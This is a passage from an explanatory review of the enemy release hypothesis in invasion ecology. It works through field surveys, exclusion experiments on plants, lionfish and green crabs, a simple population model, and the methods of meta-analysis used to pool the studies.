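Ivison and colleagues also divided the introduced plants into those that have naturalised in the garden's country and those that have not. Plants that had not naturalised had clearly less damage than native plants. The evidence that naturalised plants also had less damage than natives was weak, and the team suggests that insects may have caught up with them as they became common. But a direct comparison of the two groups found no clear difference. A statistically significant result in only one group is much weaker evidence that the groups differ than a measured difference between them would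 be. The estimate for naturalised plants is also less precise because there were fewer of those species.

Gardens have drawbacks too. Surveyors examined only one plant of each species in most gardens, and a single plant may attract fewer insects than a large wild stand. Nobody measured the introduced species in their native ranges, where some may also have had little damage, like plant D in the table.

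Evidence from wild populations is less favourable to the hypothesis. Galmán, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory*, used surveys of 788 populations of 503 plant species in 34 countries. The surveyors all followed one protocol and usually examined 60 plants per population. The shared protocol avoids a problem in some older work. Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016), in *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis*, identified eight studies whose insect data for native and introduced plants came from separate projects or different methods.

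Galmán and colleagues found that average damage was 5% for both native and introduced plants. The published version, *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* (2025), splits introduced plants into invasive species, which averaged 5% damage, and the rest, which averaged 6%. The intervals are wide (roughly 2% to 15% for introduced plants that are not invasive), so small differences could still exist.

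The team also tested whether damage was spread differently among native and introduced plants, even though the averages were equal. If ten plants lose 5% of their leaf area on average, each may have lost 5%, or one may have lost 50% and the others nothing. The population may do better in the second case, because nine plants are untouched. Introduced plants might show this uneven pattern if most insects fail to recognise them and the few that do cause heavy damage. The team measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all plants lose the same share and approaches 1 when a few plants take nearly all the damage. It would be 0 and 0.9 in the two examples above. The actual averages were practically the same, at 0.60 for native plants and 0.62 for introduced ones.

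Most of this dataset compares different species in different places, not neighbours. A native shrub in one country may be compared with an introduced herb in another. Galmán and colleagues reduced the problem by checking for effects of latitude, plant diversity, growth form and local abundance, and still found no difference in damage between native and introduced plants. Ten species had been surveyed in both their native and introduced ranges, and they showed no escape from damage either.

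That last result is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold difference between Europe and Australia. Ten species is a small sample, and surveys from around the world may combine large escapes with small ones. Europe and Australia may also be an unusually favourable pair of regions for escape. Xirocostas and colleagues suggest that future work examine how closely introduced plants are related to the plants around them. A newcomer without relatives nearby may meet few specialists able to eat it. *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores*, a field study of a remote tropical island, notes that two of the island's invasive plants belong to families with no known native members in the surrounding archipelago. Until someone repeats the measurements elsewhere, the factor of seven applies only to European herbs in Australia.

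### Damage at different latitudes

Some ecologists have proposed that studies disagree because enemy release changes with distance from the equator. Plant-eating insects are more numerous and varied in the tropics, so a newcomer there may be more likely to meet one that can eat it. *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude* (Xu, 2021) tested this with leaf-damage data on 1,098 plant species from 1960 to 2018. It compared introduced plants with native plants in general, with populations of the same species at home, and with native species in the same community. Damage was commonly lower on the introduced plants, but the difference was statistically significant only for woody plants. The difference did not change with latitude.

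The other surveys do not consistently support the result for woody plants, so growth form does not reliably predict which plants escape damage. All 16 species in the European and Australian study are non-woody, yet their escape was large. Galmán and colleagues found no clear sign that the difference between native and introduced plants depended on whether they were woody.

The evidence on latitude is more consistent. Galmán and colleagues found that average damage fell from about 8% at the equator to 3% at 70 degrees, and that it fell similarly for native and introduced plants. If a survey sampled native plants mostly in the tropics and introduced plants mostly in cooler regions, the effect of latitude could therefore look like enemy release.

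Individual species can still differ from the global pattern. In *Biogeography of a plant invasion*, Allen, Meyerson and colleagues (2017) compared native and invasive reeds in the field and found that the difference in damage between them varied with latitude. They found no genetic basis for this pattern in a common garden, so they attributed it to local conditions, which affect how tall, thick and crowded the stems are when a stem-feeding insect lays its eggs. Comparing the native and invasive reeds at one site could therefore give a different result from comparing them further north.

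### Lionfish in two oceans

Measuring a species and its neighbours in both ranges gives all four figures needed for plant A. Tuttle, Sikkel and colleagues (2016), in *Parasite-mediated enemy release and low biotic resistance may facilitate invasion*, did this for the red lionfish, a venomous Pacific predator that has spread through the Caribbean and the tropical western Atlantic. In one experiment in the Bahamas, a single lionfish reduced the number of small fish on a patch of reef by 79% in five weeks. According to Tuttle and colleagues, nobody had made both kinds of comparison in both ranges for any marine invader before.

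The team caught lionfish at two places in each ocean, along with other predatory fish of similar size from the same reefs. They washed and scraped parasites from the gills and skin and dissected the gut and muscle. They excluded isopods, a group of small crustaceans, because the number on a fish can change tenfold within a day.

| Place | Lionfish are | Lionfish examined | Share infected | Other predatory fish on the same reefs |
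|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | native | 14 | 71% | no clear difference |
| Philippines | native | 29 | 97% | no clear difference |
| Bahamas | introduced | 47 | 43% | grunts, squirrelfish and snappers infected more often; groupers similar |
| Cayman Islands | introduced | 91 | 26% | grunts and squirrelfish infected more often; groupers similar |

Lionfish are less parasitised where they have invaded than in their home range, and less parasitised than most of the native fish around them. The Pacific comparison makes the case for escape more convincing, because lionfish that resisted parasites everywhere should also have been infected less often than their neighbours at home, and they were not. That comparison is limited in the Philippines, where almost every lionfish carried parasites and the other fish could hardly have been infected more often. In Guam the sample was small, and lionfish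 carried fewer parasites per fish than emperors, snappers and groupers did.

The study's summary describes lionfish as at least 18 times less likely than native fish to host a parasite in the Bahamas, and at least 40 times less likely in the Cayman Islands. These figures leave out the groupers, and they are ratios of odds (infected fish divided by uninfected fish), which exaggerate the difference when infection is common. In the Bahamas, 20 lionfish were infected and 27 were not, so the odds were 0.74. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of about 13 to 1, or 93% infected. Native fish were therefore roughly twice as likely as lionfish to carry a parasite. The same calculation for the Cayman Islands gives between three and four times. (Both figures are approximate, because the published ratios also adjust for the size of the fish.)

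The exception for groupers matters because, of the native fish in the study, groupers have the diet most like that of lionfish and probably lose out to them in competition. Atlantic lionfish had no measurable advantage over groupers in parasites. They resemble plant A when compared with groupers and plant B when compared with grunts.

The choice of home population also affects the result. Philippine lionfish had about 5.3 times as many parasites per fish as those in the Bahamas, but they also had 4.9 times as many as those in Guam, where lionfish are also native. Much of the difference came from one gill copepod, a small crustacean that biologists have found only on lionfish and their close relatives. It lived on 27 of the 29 Philippine fish and on none of the lionfish from the other three places. The founders of the Atlantic population may never have carried it if they came from somewhere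 like Guam. They may also have lost it before they reached the sea, because they probably arrived through the aquarium trade, where dealers often treat fish with chemicals that remove external parasites.

Atlantic lionfish grow faster, reach a larger size and live at higher densities than Pacific ones, as enemy release predicts. However, Tuttle and colleagues did not test whether parasites slow lionfish growth or shorten their lives. The closest evidence they cite comes from a goby, a small reef fish, in which seven gill copepods were associated with slower growth, smaller reproductive organs and a higher death rate. Philippine lionfish also carry about seven gill copepods on average, but lionfish are much larger than gobies, so the same number may harm them far less.

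## Measuring whether fewer enemies mean better growth and larger populations

Atlantic lionfish may grow faster because they carry fewer parasites, or because Atlantic reefs offer more food. An exclusion experiment could separate these explanations.

Damage scores cannot replace such an experiment, because a species can lose less tissue to enemies than its competitor does and still be harmed more. *Biotic interactions and plant invasions* (Mitchell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the Chinese tallow tree, an invasive species that lost a smaller share of its leaf area to herbivores than a native competitor did. When researchers excluded the herbivores, the tallow tree benefited more than its competitor, because it copes less well with losing leaves.

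### Removing enemies in both ranges

An exclusion experiment in both ranges compares four groups. Suppose an imaginary plant produces these average numbers of seeds:

| Range | With enemies | Enemies removed | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Introduced | 200 | 220 | 10% |

The plant gains more from removal at home, as enemy release predicts. With enemies present, it produces twice as many seeds abroad as at home, and the four numbers show how much of that difference is due to enemies:

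200/100 = (1.5 ÷ 1.1) × (220/150)

2.0 = 1.36 × 1.47

The factor of 1.36 comes from weaker enemy effects abroad. The factor of 1.47 is the difference that remains when neither range has enemies, and it might come from better soil or fewer competitors. Release from enemies therefore explains slightly less than half of this plant's advantage. A survey that didn't remove enemies would have found only the doubling, and researchers might have attributed all of it to missing enemies.

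The calculation works only if the treatment removes enemies and changes nothing else. A pesticide might stunt or stimulate the plant directly, so researchers need to test it on plants that have no pests. Soil treatments are harder to interpret, because sterilizing soil kills helpful microbes along with harmful ones. As Colautti and colleagues point out, a plant that gains less from sterilized soil abroad may have fewer harmful microbes there or more helpful ones.

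Colautti and colleagues reviewed twelve biogeographic studies from the decade before 2004, and only four of them removed enemies. Two of the four supported the hypothesis without qualification, and both dealt with soil microbes.

### A shrub that enemies keep out of the forest

The shrub *Clidemia hirta* does not grow in shaded forest understory in its native Central and South America, but it invades forests in Hawaii. In *Natural‐enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*, DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes (2004) tested whether natural enemies keep it out of forests in its native range. They planted it in open ground and in forest understory, in both Costa Rica and Hawaii, and sprayed the plants with insecticide, fungicide, both, or only water.

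In the Costa Rican understory, survival increased by 12% with insecticide, 19% with fungicide and 41% with both. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, so insects and fungi may be more dangerous together than alone. Spraying had no effect on survival in open ground in Costa Rica, or in either habitat in Hawaii. Fungicide also made the surviving plants grow faster in both Costa Rican habitats, but not in Hawaii.

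These results fit enemy release closely. Enemies killed the shrub in Costa Rica but not in Hawaii, and they killed it in the forest, the habitat where the shrub has expanded. The results also show that a damage score can be a poor measure of harm. Plants sprayed only with water were missing five times as much leaf area in Costa Rica as in Hawaii, but damage did not differ between open and shaded sites. Plants could apparently survive this leaf loss in the open but often died from it in the shade, perhaps because shaded plants get too little light to replace what they lose.

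Colautti and colleagues did not count this experiment as unconditional support, because enemies reduced survival in only one habitat. But the shrub's absence from that habitat in its native range is what the hypothesis was meant to explain. If DeWalt and colleagues had worked only in open ground, where the shrub grows in its native range, they would have found no effect on survival and missed the enemies' main influence on where it grows.

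In a 2003 dissertation, DeWalt tested whether the shrub invaded Hawaiian forests because it had evolved there into a better shade plant. Costa Rican and Hawaiian plants grown together in high and low light showed few ecologically important differences in growth or photosynthesis. This makes an evolved change less likely and supports an immediate benefit from losing enemies. However, the two populations differed markedly in their genes, and the Hawaiian one was more varied, so Hawaii's founders may have come from somewhere other than Costa Rica. If so, the enemies in their source region could be weaker or stronger than the ones in the experiment.

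Better survival of planted shrubs also doesn't show that the population is larger. DeWalt followed two Hawaiian populations for three years and projected from the data that introducing enemies could reduce their growth rates.

### Houndstongue makes more seed but gains little

Houndstongue is a European wildflower that reached North America through contaminated animal feed in the mid-nineteenth century. Six western US states list it as a noxious weed. In *Testing hypotheses for exotic plant success*, Williams, Auge and Maron (2010) found an average of 10.9 adult plants per square metre at sites in Montana, compared with 2.7 in Germany and Hungary, a fourfold difference. They then asked how much of the difference came from the absence of insect enemies and how much from the plant's response to disturbed soil.

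The team chose three sites in Germany and three in Montana with similar climates. At two of the German sites and all three in Montana, they treated half the plants with insecticide every three weeks from April to September and gave the others water. In a greenhouse test, the insecticide itself neither helped nor harmed the plants. In a separate experiment at all six sites, they cleared and dug small plots to imitate disturbance by burrowing animals, sowed 80 seeds in each, and compared the seedlings with those in undisturbed plots.

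| Measurement | Germany (native) | Montana (introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated plants with a specialist root weevil | 83% | none (weevil absent) |
| Effect of insecticide on seed production | 35% more seed | no effect |
| Effect of insecticide on plant survival | no effect | no effect |
| Ground naturally disturbed | 12% | 11% |
| Effect of digging on seedling survival | little | large increase |

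Leaf damage did not differ significantly between the two ranges, so a survey of leaves would have missed the plant's escape from its root weevil. The experiment detected the escape because it measured the loss of seed production, whichever insects caused it. The result from Montana is less certain than the German one because only a few dozen experimental plants flowered there.

To find out how the 35% increase in seed affected the population, the team put their measurements into a model that estimates λ, the number by which a population multiplies each year. If λ is 1.1, for example, 1,000 plants become 1,100 a year later. Removing insects in Germany raised λ by only 0.054, or 54 extra plants per 1,000 a year. The team also simulated the reverse, giving the Montana plants the seed losses that specialist insects cause in Europe, and λ fell by 0.034.

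The gain is small partly because houndstongue takes at least two years to flower. In a population where every plant flowers in its second year and then dies, 35% more seed raises the yearly multiplier by 16% (√1.35 ≈ 1.16). If every plant flowers in its fourth year instead, the gain is only 8%. The gain is also small because removing insects increased seed production but had no detectable effect on survival.

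Disturbance mattered much more than escape from insects. Both ranges had about the same amount of disturbed ground, but houndstongue responded to it differently. In Montana, few seedlings survived their first year in undisturbed plots, and many more survived where the team had dug up the soil. In Germany, other plants quickly covered the bare soil. Williams and colleagues conclude that the response to disturbance contributes more than insect escape to houndstongue's abundance in Montana, at least in the places they studied.

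A small change in λ can still have a large effect on population size if it lasts long enough. A steady population whose λ rises from 1 to 1.054 doubles in about 13 years, unless crowding or something else stops it. The model also estimated that λ was below one on average in both ranges, which would mean that even the dense Montana populations were shrinking. Williams and colleagues therefore compare treatments within a range instead of relying on the absolute values. Those comparisons show which factor changes the growth rate more, but not how many of the extra plants in Montana are due to each factor.

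The insecticide also left soil microbes in place, so the experiment cannot rule out all enemies as a cause. Disturbance and enemy escape may also be connected. *Effects of soil fungi, disturbance and propagule pressure on exotic plant recruitment*, by Maron, Waller and colleagues, summarises earlier work on yellow starthistle, which responded more to disturbance in Argentina and California than in its native Turkey. Soil microbes from its native region also suppressed its growth more than those from the regions it invaded. The researchers suggested that escape from its native microbes might explain why the plant makes better use of disturbed ground abroad. If something similar happens in houndstongue, part of its response to disturbance would be due to enemy release.

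### Green crabs and a castrating barnacle

The evidence on the European green crab covers far more of the world but is correlational. For *Release from parasites as natural enemies*, Torchin, Lafferty and Kuris (2001) trapped crabs in Europe, on both coasts of the United States, in South Africa and in Tasmania. They measured the width of each crab's shell and the weight of crabs per trap, and dissected at least 20 crabs from each site. They also recorded missing limbs, because a crab seized by a predator can shed the limb and escape.

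The parasites of most interest were castrators, mainly the barnacle *Sacculina carcini*, which stops an infected crab from growing and reproducing. Castrators infected an average of 16% of crabs in Europe, but the team found none in the introduced populations. Crabs in those populations were on average 1.3 times as wide as in Europe, and the catch per trap was 1.6 times as heavy. Missing limbs were no less common abroad (32% of crabs, compared with 24% in Europe), so the crabs do not appear to have escaped their predators.

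A difference between Europe and other continents could have many causes, so the team also compared sites within Europe. Crabs were smaller where castrating parasites were more common. The share of castrated crabs accounted for 64% of the variation in average width across 11 sites and 36% of the variation in catch across 12 sites. Latitude, habitat quality, missing limbs and the other parasites showed no significant relationship with width or catch.

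The team's fitted lines for the European sites give a rough estimate of how much the castrators could explain. The lines give an average crab width of 45.5 millimetres where there are no castrators and about 39.6 where 16% of crabs are castrated. If the relationship is causal, losing the castrators would make crabs about 15% wider, which is half the observed difference. The same calculation gives an increase in catch of about 50%, most of the observed 60%.

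A heavier catch can contain fewer crabs if the crabs are bigger. By the team's formula, a crab 1.3 times as wide weighs about 2.1 times as much. If every crab were of average size, a catch 1.6 times as heavy would therefore contain about a quarter fewer crabs. This is only a rough guide because the averages come from partly different sites, but it suggests that the introduced crabs are bigger but not more numerous. The data cannot show whether they are bigger because they grow faster or live longer.

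A third factor, such as pollution, could make crabs small and infection common in the same places by slowing growth and weakening resistance to parasites. Torchin and colleagues reject this explanation because infected crabs were about the same size as uninfected crabs from the same sites. They argue that if pollution were responsible, the infected crabs should still have been smaller, because infection stops growth.

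That argument is not decisive. If the barnacle stunts crabs, infected crabs should be smaller than their uninfected neighbours whether or not pollution plays a part, so the parasite explanation also has trouble accounting for the missing difference. Uninfected crabs must also have been smaller at heavily infected sites. The team suggests several possible reasons, such as uninfected crabs using up resources to resist the barnacle, but had not yet tested them. Their case is better supported by the finding that the introduced crabs were large in both degraded and clean habitats.

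An accidental introduction in Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, provides more direct evidence that castrators can reduce a population. In the early 1960s, oyster shipments from the Gulf of Mexico brought in a related castrating barnacle. It infected two species of mud crab, and both soon became rare. A third species, which had been rare and which the barnacle could not infect, became the bay's dominant mud crab. Although there was no barnacle-free bay for comparison and these are not green crabs, the decline followed the barnacle's arrival.

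Green crabs in Victoria, in southern Australia, are an exception among the introduced populations. Many carry larval tapeworms, and the crabs are small and scarce enough that people do not consider them pests. In nearby Tasmania, tapeworms are rare and the crabs are large and abundant. The adult tapeworms live in a ray that is absent from Tasmania's east coast, and infection may make crabs easier for the ray to catch. This pattern fits enemy release, although the two regions may differ in many other ways.

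### Enemies that do little at home

No species can gain more from losing its enemies than those enemies took from it. If removing every herbivore in the native range raises a plant's seed production by 5%, then losing the same herbivores abroad should raise it by about 5% at most. (Compensatory release, in which a plant saves resources on defence, is the exception.)

The effect of enemies in the native range shows how much release is possible. Prior, Powell and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from community ecology into the role of enemy release*, pooled studies of this effect in different groups of organisms. They found that enemies had stronger effects in water than on land. The effects were strong for marine organisms and freshwater plants, and particularly weak for land plants.

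Experiments in both the native and invaded ranges have been largely limited to land plants, the group that benefits least from escaping its enemies, if these averages are a good guide. Prior and colleagues recommend more work on aquatic invaders. Enemies tend to matter in the green crab's group, but Torchin and colleagues had only correlational data for the crab.

Houndstongue is consistent with the weak average for land plants. Williams and colleagues cite a review of native plants in which herbivores other than seed-eaters lowered λ by 0.11 on average, with a wide margin of error. Their own figure of 0.054 is lower but well within the range the review found. But enemies strongly affect another land plant, *Clidemia hirta*, in one habitat, so an average for a whole group cannot show whether enemies control a particular species in a particular place.

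Spotted knapweed forms near-monocultures in parts of Montana but is much sparser in Europe. Maron and colleagues applied fungicide to small plots at four grassland sites in each range and sowed knapweed seed in them. If soil fungi hold knapweed back in Europe, the fungicide should have helped it there. It had no effect in either range on how many seedlings appeared or how many plants established, so soil fungi don't explain why more plants established in Montana overall.

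This is evidence against fungi limiting knapweed in Europe at the stage when seeds become young plants. Insects or fungi that attack older plants might still limit it there. The fungicide may also have killed some helpful fungi, which would hide a benefit from removing harmful ones. Maron and colleagues raise this possibility because European plots with fungicide had somewhat fewer adult plants than plots without it.

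### Deaths that crowding would have caused anyway

An enemy may kill many individuals without changing the size of the population. Suppose 1,000 seedlings come up in a patch with room for 100 adult plants. Without enemies, crowding kills 900 of them. If insects eat 500 seedlings early on, crowding kills only 400 of the rest, and the patch still ends up with 100 adults. Ecologists call this compensation, because lower losses to crowding make up for the losses to enemies. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to compensatory release.

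If an introduced plant escaped those insects, twice as many of its seedlings would survive the early weeks, but it would have no more adults. An exclusion experiment that ended after a month would therefore show a large benefit, even though none would remain once the plants matured.

The surviving seedlings can only partly compensate if the insects eat 950, because only 50 remain to fill 100 places and the number of adults falls by half. Timing also matters, because insects that kill 50 of the 100 adults after the crowding is over cause the same drop, though they kill far fewer plants than the insects that ate 500 seedlings. The surviving adults can sometimes make up part of the loss by producing more seed.

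Researchers can test whether crowding limits a population by adding seeds. If the patch is already full, extra seeds will not produce extra adults. Maron and colleagues sowed either 100 or 300 knapweed seeds in plots 30 centimetres square, and more plants established in the plots with more seed, in both ranges. In the houndstongue plots, a seedling's chance of surviving its first year did not depend on the number of seedlings in the plot. At these densities, crowding did not fully offset an increase in seeds or seedlings for either plant, so enemies that destroy their seeds could reduce their numbers.

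However, Maron and colleagues avoided sites with dense stands of knapweed, because the plant may already have changed the soil there. Crowding is likely to be strongest in those stands, so enemy escape might help knapweed spread into new ground but add little once it has filled the space. Experiments at the edge and in the middle of an invasion could therefore produce different results, even with the same plant and insects.

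### The same count with very different gains

A species can lose most of its enemies and still suffer most of the harm, and a simple model shows what that means for the size of a population. Let N be the size of a population and K the number that its habitat can support without enemies. Let r be its yearly growth rate when neither crowding nor enemies hold it back, and m the yearly death rate from enemies. The population then changes at this rate:

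dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN

The first term is growth, which slows as the population approaches K. The second is deaths from enemies. The population stops changing when the two are equal, at

N* = K(1 − m/r)

Suppose K is 1,000, r is 0.5, and 16 parasite species together cause an m of 0.2 in the native range. The population settles at 600. In the introduced range it has 7 parasite species, as in the averages UCSB reported for introduced animals, with everything else the same. The table shows what happens if all 16 parasites are equally harmful, and if one adds 0.15 to m while the other 15 together add 0.05.

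| Parasites present | Mortality from parasites, m | Population, N* | Gain over native range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 (native range) | 0.200 | 600 | none |
| 7, all equally harmful | 0.088 | 825 | 38% |
| 7, without the worst one | 0.023 | 953 | 59% |
| 7, including the worst one | 0.170 | 660 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 67% |

Going from 16 parasites to 7 can therefore increase the population by between 10% and 59%. If chance alone decides which 7 remain, the worst parasite is among them 7 times in 16, and the average population over many introductions is 825, the same as when all parasites are equally harmful. A study of many species could find a sizable average gain from losing parasites even though some species gained a lot and others very little.

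The bottom row shows the most this species could gain. If its parasites caused mortality of only 0.02 at home, the native population would be 960, and losing every parasite would add about 4%. A higher growth rate also reduces the possible gain, because a fast-growing species replaces its losses more easily. With an r of 2 and the original m of 0.2, the native population would be 900 and the largest possible gain 11%.

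The model assumes that each parasite adds a fixed amount to the death rate and that parasites don't affect one another, but the *Clidemia* experiment suggests that two kinds of enemy can do more harm together than separately. The model also treats new parasites as no more harmful than old ones, although more than half of the 7 in UCSB's averages are new to the host. Finally, it covers only parasites that kill. A castrating barnacle would mainly lower the birth rate, so the equation would have to include it as a reduction in r.

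A fixed death rate is unrealistic for infections that spread more easily in a crowd. If mortality instead rises in proportion to the number of hosts, and is still 0.2 at 600 hosts, the gain from having 7 equally harmful parasites falls from 38% to 29%, because the larger population suffers more from the parasites that remain. The range of possible gains is almost as wide as before, from 6% to 55%.

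Because of compensation, parasites that kill only young animals that would have starved anyway should add nothing to m, however many they kill. The model has no age groups to account for this, so anyone applying it to a real species would need to know when in the host's life the deaths occur.

The model also assumes a closed population that has reached a stable size, with the same r and K in both ranges. A recent arrival may still be far below its final number, and the ranges may differ in food, climate or competitors. Houndstongue seedlings, for example, survive better on disturbed ground in Montana than in Germany. In the model, that would mean a higher r or K in the introduced range, which would make the population there larger even if the plant had lost no enemies.

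## Pooling the studies and reading the disagreement

*Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* reports that ecologists had published more than 950 studies on enemy release and related ideas by February 2020. It says that only about half of the findings are consistent with escape from enemies, but it cites reviews from 2002 and 2004 for that figure, so the figure excludes later studies. With this many studies, a reader can find some to support almost any view of the hypothesis. To see what the studies show as a group, researchers either count how many support the hypothesis and how many don't, or average their results.

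### Counting studies

Colautti and colleagues found 25 studies from the decade before 2004, of which 15 at least partly supported the hypothesis. Results differed sharply between the two study designs. The hypothesis was supported by 11 of the 12 biogeographic studies but only 4 of the 13 community studies, and another 4 community studies pointed the opposite way.

Counting the studies on each side gives every study equal weight, whatever its size. In Colautti and colleagues' list, all four community studies that supported the hypothesis compared a single pair of species. One of the four opposing studies covered 767 plants and found more kinds of pathogen on introduced grasses than on native ones.

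Counting significant results also works badly when studies are small. Suppose ten studies each find that an introduced plant suffers a quarter less damage than its neighbours, but each examined too few plants to rule out chance. The count would be zero out of ten. Yet if there were no real difference, all ten would point the same way only about once in 500 times.

A count of studies is more useful when it separates the claims within the hypothesis, as Heger and Jeschke did in 2014. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, report that this review found numerically more evidence against the hypothesis than for it, with better support for some parts than others. Drawing on it and a later review, they conclude that invasive species often have fewer or less abundant pathogens than in their native range, but that there is little evidence that they have fewer generalist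 pathogens than native species, suffer less damage or perform better. Much of the disagreement is therefore between studies that tested different claims.

### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis averages the sizes of the results instead of counting verdicts. The studies use different units, such as leaf area or parasites per fish, so the analyst first converts each result to a common scale. A popular choice is the log response ratio:

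L = ln(enemy pressure on the introduced population ÷ enemy pressure on the comparison population)

The comparison population is either the same species at home or a native species nearby. If a plant loses 6% of its leaf area abroad and 20% at home, L is ln 0.3, or −1.20. A negative value means less pressure on the introduced population, and zero means no difference.

On a log scale, halving and doubling are equal and opposite changes, −0.69 and +0.69. If enemy pressure halves for one species and doubles for another, the average log ratio is zero. The plain ratios, 0.5 and 2, would average 1.25, which would look like an overall increase when there was none.

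One drawback is that zero has no logarithm. Castrating parasites infected 16% of green crabs in Europe and none of those examined abroad, so this case, the most complete escape possible, has no log ratio. Analysts can leave such cases out or add a small number to both percentages, but the log ratio then depends on the number added. Here, adding one percentage point gives −2.8, and adding a tenth of a point gives −5.1.

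The next step is to weight the results so that precise ones count for more. The usual weight is 1/v, where v is the variance due to sampling error. In a small example from *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis*, Meijer and colleagues pooled four datasets on the number of insects on plants in their native and introduced ranges. They used another common scale, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation among plant species. Positive numbers mean more insects in the native range. The weights below follow from the published intervals.

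| Plant species in dataset | Difference (95% interval) | Share of weight (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.67 (−0.12 to 1.46) | 45% |
| 12 | 0.57 (−0.24 to 1.39) | 42% |
| 2 | −0.34 (−2.32 to 1.63) | 7% |
| 2 | 0.96 (−1.11 to 3.02) | 7% |
| All four pooled | 0.58 (0.05 to 1.10) | |

Each dataset's interval includes zero, so someone counting significant results would find none. The pooled interval excludes zero because the four imprecise estimates are more precise together than any one is alone.

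Weighting by precision alone assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, which is implausible for a grass in California and a lionfish in the Bahamas. A random-effects model assumes that the true effects differ, estimates their variance (τ²), and changes each weight to 1/(v + τ²). This stops one large study from dominating. In three imaginary studies, enemy pressure on the introduced species is 20%, 80% and 200% of the comparison level. The first study is very precise, with a v of 0.01, and the other two have a v of 0.25. Weighting by precision alone gives an average of 23%, almost the same as the first study. If τ² is 1, the random-effects average is 62%.

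A random-effects analysis therefore produces two results, the average effect and the spread of effects around it. More studies make the average more certain but do not reduce the spread. With 400 very precise studies and a τ of 1, the 95% interval for the average would extend only about 10% either way, but the true effect for a newly studied species could still be seven times larger or smaller than the average.

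### Plants, insects and damage

An earlier synthesis of plants and their herbivores, from 2006, found more kinds of insect on plants at home than abroad. The insects missing abroad were disproportionately specialists and species that feed on reproductive parts such as seeds. Native plants also suffered more damage than their invasive relatives, but plants suffered only marginally more damage at home than abroad. Too few studies had examined herbivores' effects on plant populations to draw a conclusion. Meijer and colleagues caution that the synthesis covered few plant species and combined anecdotal observations with years of field data.

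Their own synthesis used 68 datasets from 44 articles, covering more than 700 plant species. It separately analyzed the number of insect species, the number of individual insects and the amount of damage.

| Measure | Comparison | Datasets with more on the native side | Datasets pooled | Pooled difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect species | Native neighbours | 19 of 22 | 16 | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.89) |
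| Insect species | Native range | 11 of 11 | 4 | 1.59 (−0.19 to 3.37) |
| Individual insects | Native neighbours | 10 of 14 | 10 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Individual insects | Native range | 3 of 4 | 4 | 0.58 (0.05 to 1.10) |
| Damage | Native neighbours | 10 of 13 | 8 | 0.91 (−1.89 to 3.70) |
| Damage | Native range | 4 of 4 | none | none |

The abstract doesn't match these results on two points. It describes the difference in the number of insect species between ranges as significant, although the interval includes zero. It also reports a tendency towards more individual insects on native plants only for the comparison with neighbours, but the significant result was for the comparison between ranges.

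The second row also shows a weakness of pooling, because a simple count of the datasets is more informative there than the pooled estimate. The method needed at least two plant species on each side to calculate a standard deviation among species, so it excluded seven of the eleven datasets. All eleven had more insect species at home, which would happen about once in 2,000 times if the direction were a matter of chance.

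Meijer and colleagues report that damage did not differ between native and introduced neighbours. Their interval includes zero, but also a difference more than five times as large as the one for insect species. (The published test statistic implies a narrower interval, which still includes zero.) The estimate is imprecise partly because in one dataset, which compared two native species with four introduced ones, the difference was more than ten standard deviations. With so few species, the standard deviation can be tiny by chance, which inflates a difference measured in those units. Pooling the other seven datasets by a standard random-effects method gives a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.9, which is compatible with no difference or a moderate one.

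Chun, van Kleunen and Dawson (2010), in *The role of enemy release, tolerance and resistance in plant invasions*, asked whether invasive species suffer less damage than native ones and whether they perform better when enemies are present. Overall, they found neither. Enemies reduced the performance of invasive species more than that of natives, so the invaders tolerated damage less well, but the two groups performed about equally with enemies present. For example, enemies might reduce an invader's growth from 120 to 90 and a native plant's from 100 to 90. The invader would then outgrow the native only when enemies were absent. The results did not depend on how closely the invader was related to the native species.

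This is evidence against the idea that invaders generally have an advantage over their neighbours because enemies harm them less. It does not show that the invaders gained nothing by leaving their native ranges, because Chun and colleagues did not compare them with populations there.

### Seven hundred contrasts

The broadest synthesis is *How strong is enemy release?*, a 2023 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In it, Zeng, Schembri and colleagues compiled 691 measurements of enemy release in plants, animals and algae, on land and in water around the world. They call each measurement a contrast because it compares an introduced population with a native one. The native population belonged to the same species in 311 contrasts and to a related native species in the other 380.

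On average, introduced species experienced 30% as much enemy pressure as they did at home, and 57% as much as related native species. These averages are close to the figures for plant B in the earlier table of imaginary plants, which had escaped 70% of its damage and suffered half as much as its neighbours. However, the two averages come from different sets of comparisons, so they don't show that any one species has both advantages.

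The averages also combine different kinds of measurement. Release was consistently strong when researchers counted kinds of enemy, intermediate when they measured damage, and not significant when they measured host fitness (survival, growth or reproduction). An average of all three therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind it includes. If fewer studies had counted parasites and more had measured growth, the overall figures would probably have shown less release.

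This helps explain why Zeng and colleagues found an overall advantage over native relatives while Chun and colleagues found no overall difference in damage. The studies also differ in methods and species, so the type of measurement may not explain the whole disagreement. Release was stronger in molluscs and fish than in insects and algae, a pattern Meijer and colleagues could not have detected from their data on plants.

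In 36% of the contrasts, the introduced population faced more enemy pressure than the native one. The preprint's abstract doesn't break this figure down by the two designs. In Meijer and colleagues' synthesis, only 10 of the 68 datasets pointed in the unexpected direction, partly because many of the datasets average several plants, which hides exceptions, and nearly half count insect species, the measurement that shows the strongest release.

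### What the average says about one species

The 36% also makes it possible to estimate how much the contrasts vary. The calculation assumes that the 30% and 57% are averages of log ratios, converted back to percentages. As logarithms, they are −1.20 and −0.56. Weighted by the number of contrasts, the overall average is

(311 × −1.20 + 380 × −0.56) ÷ 691 ≈ −0.85

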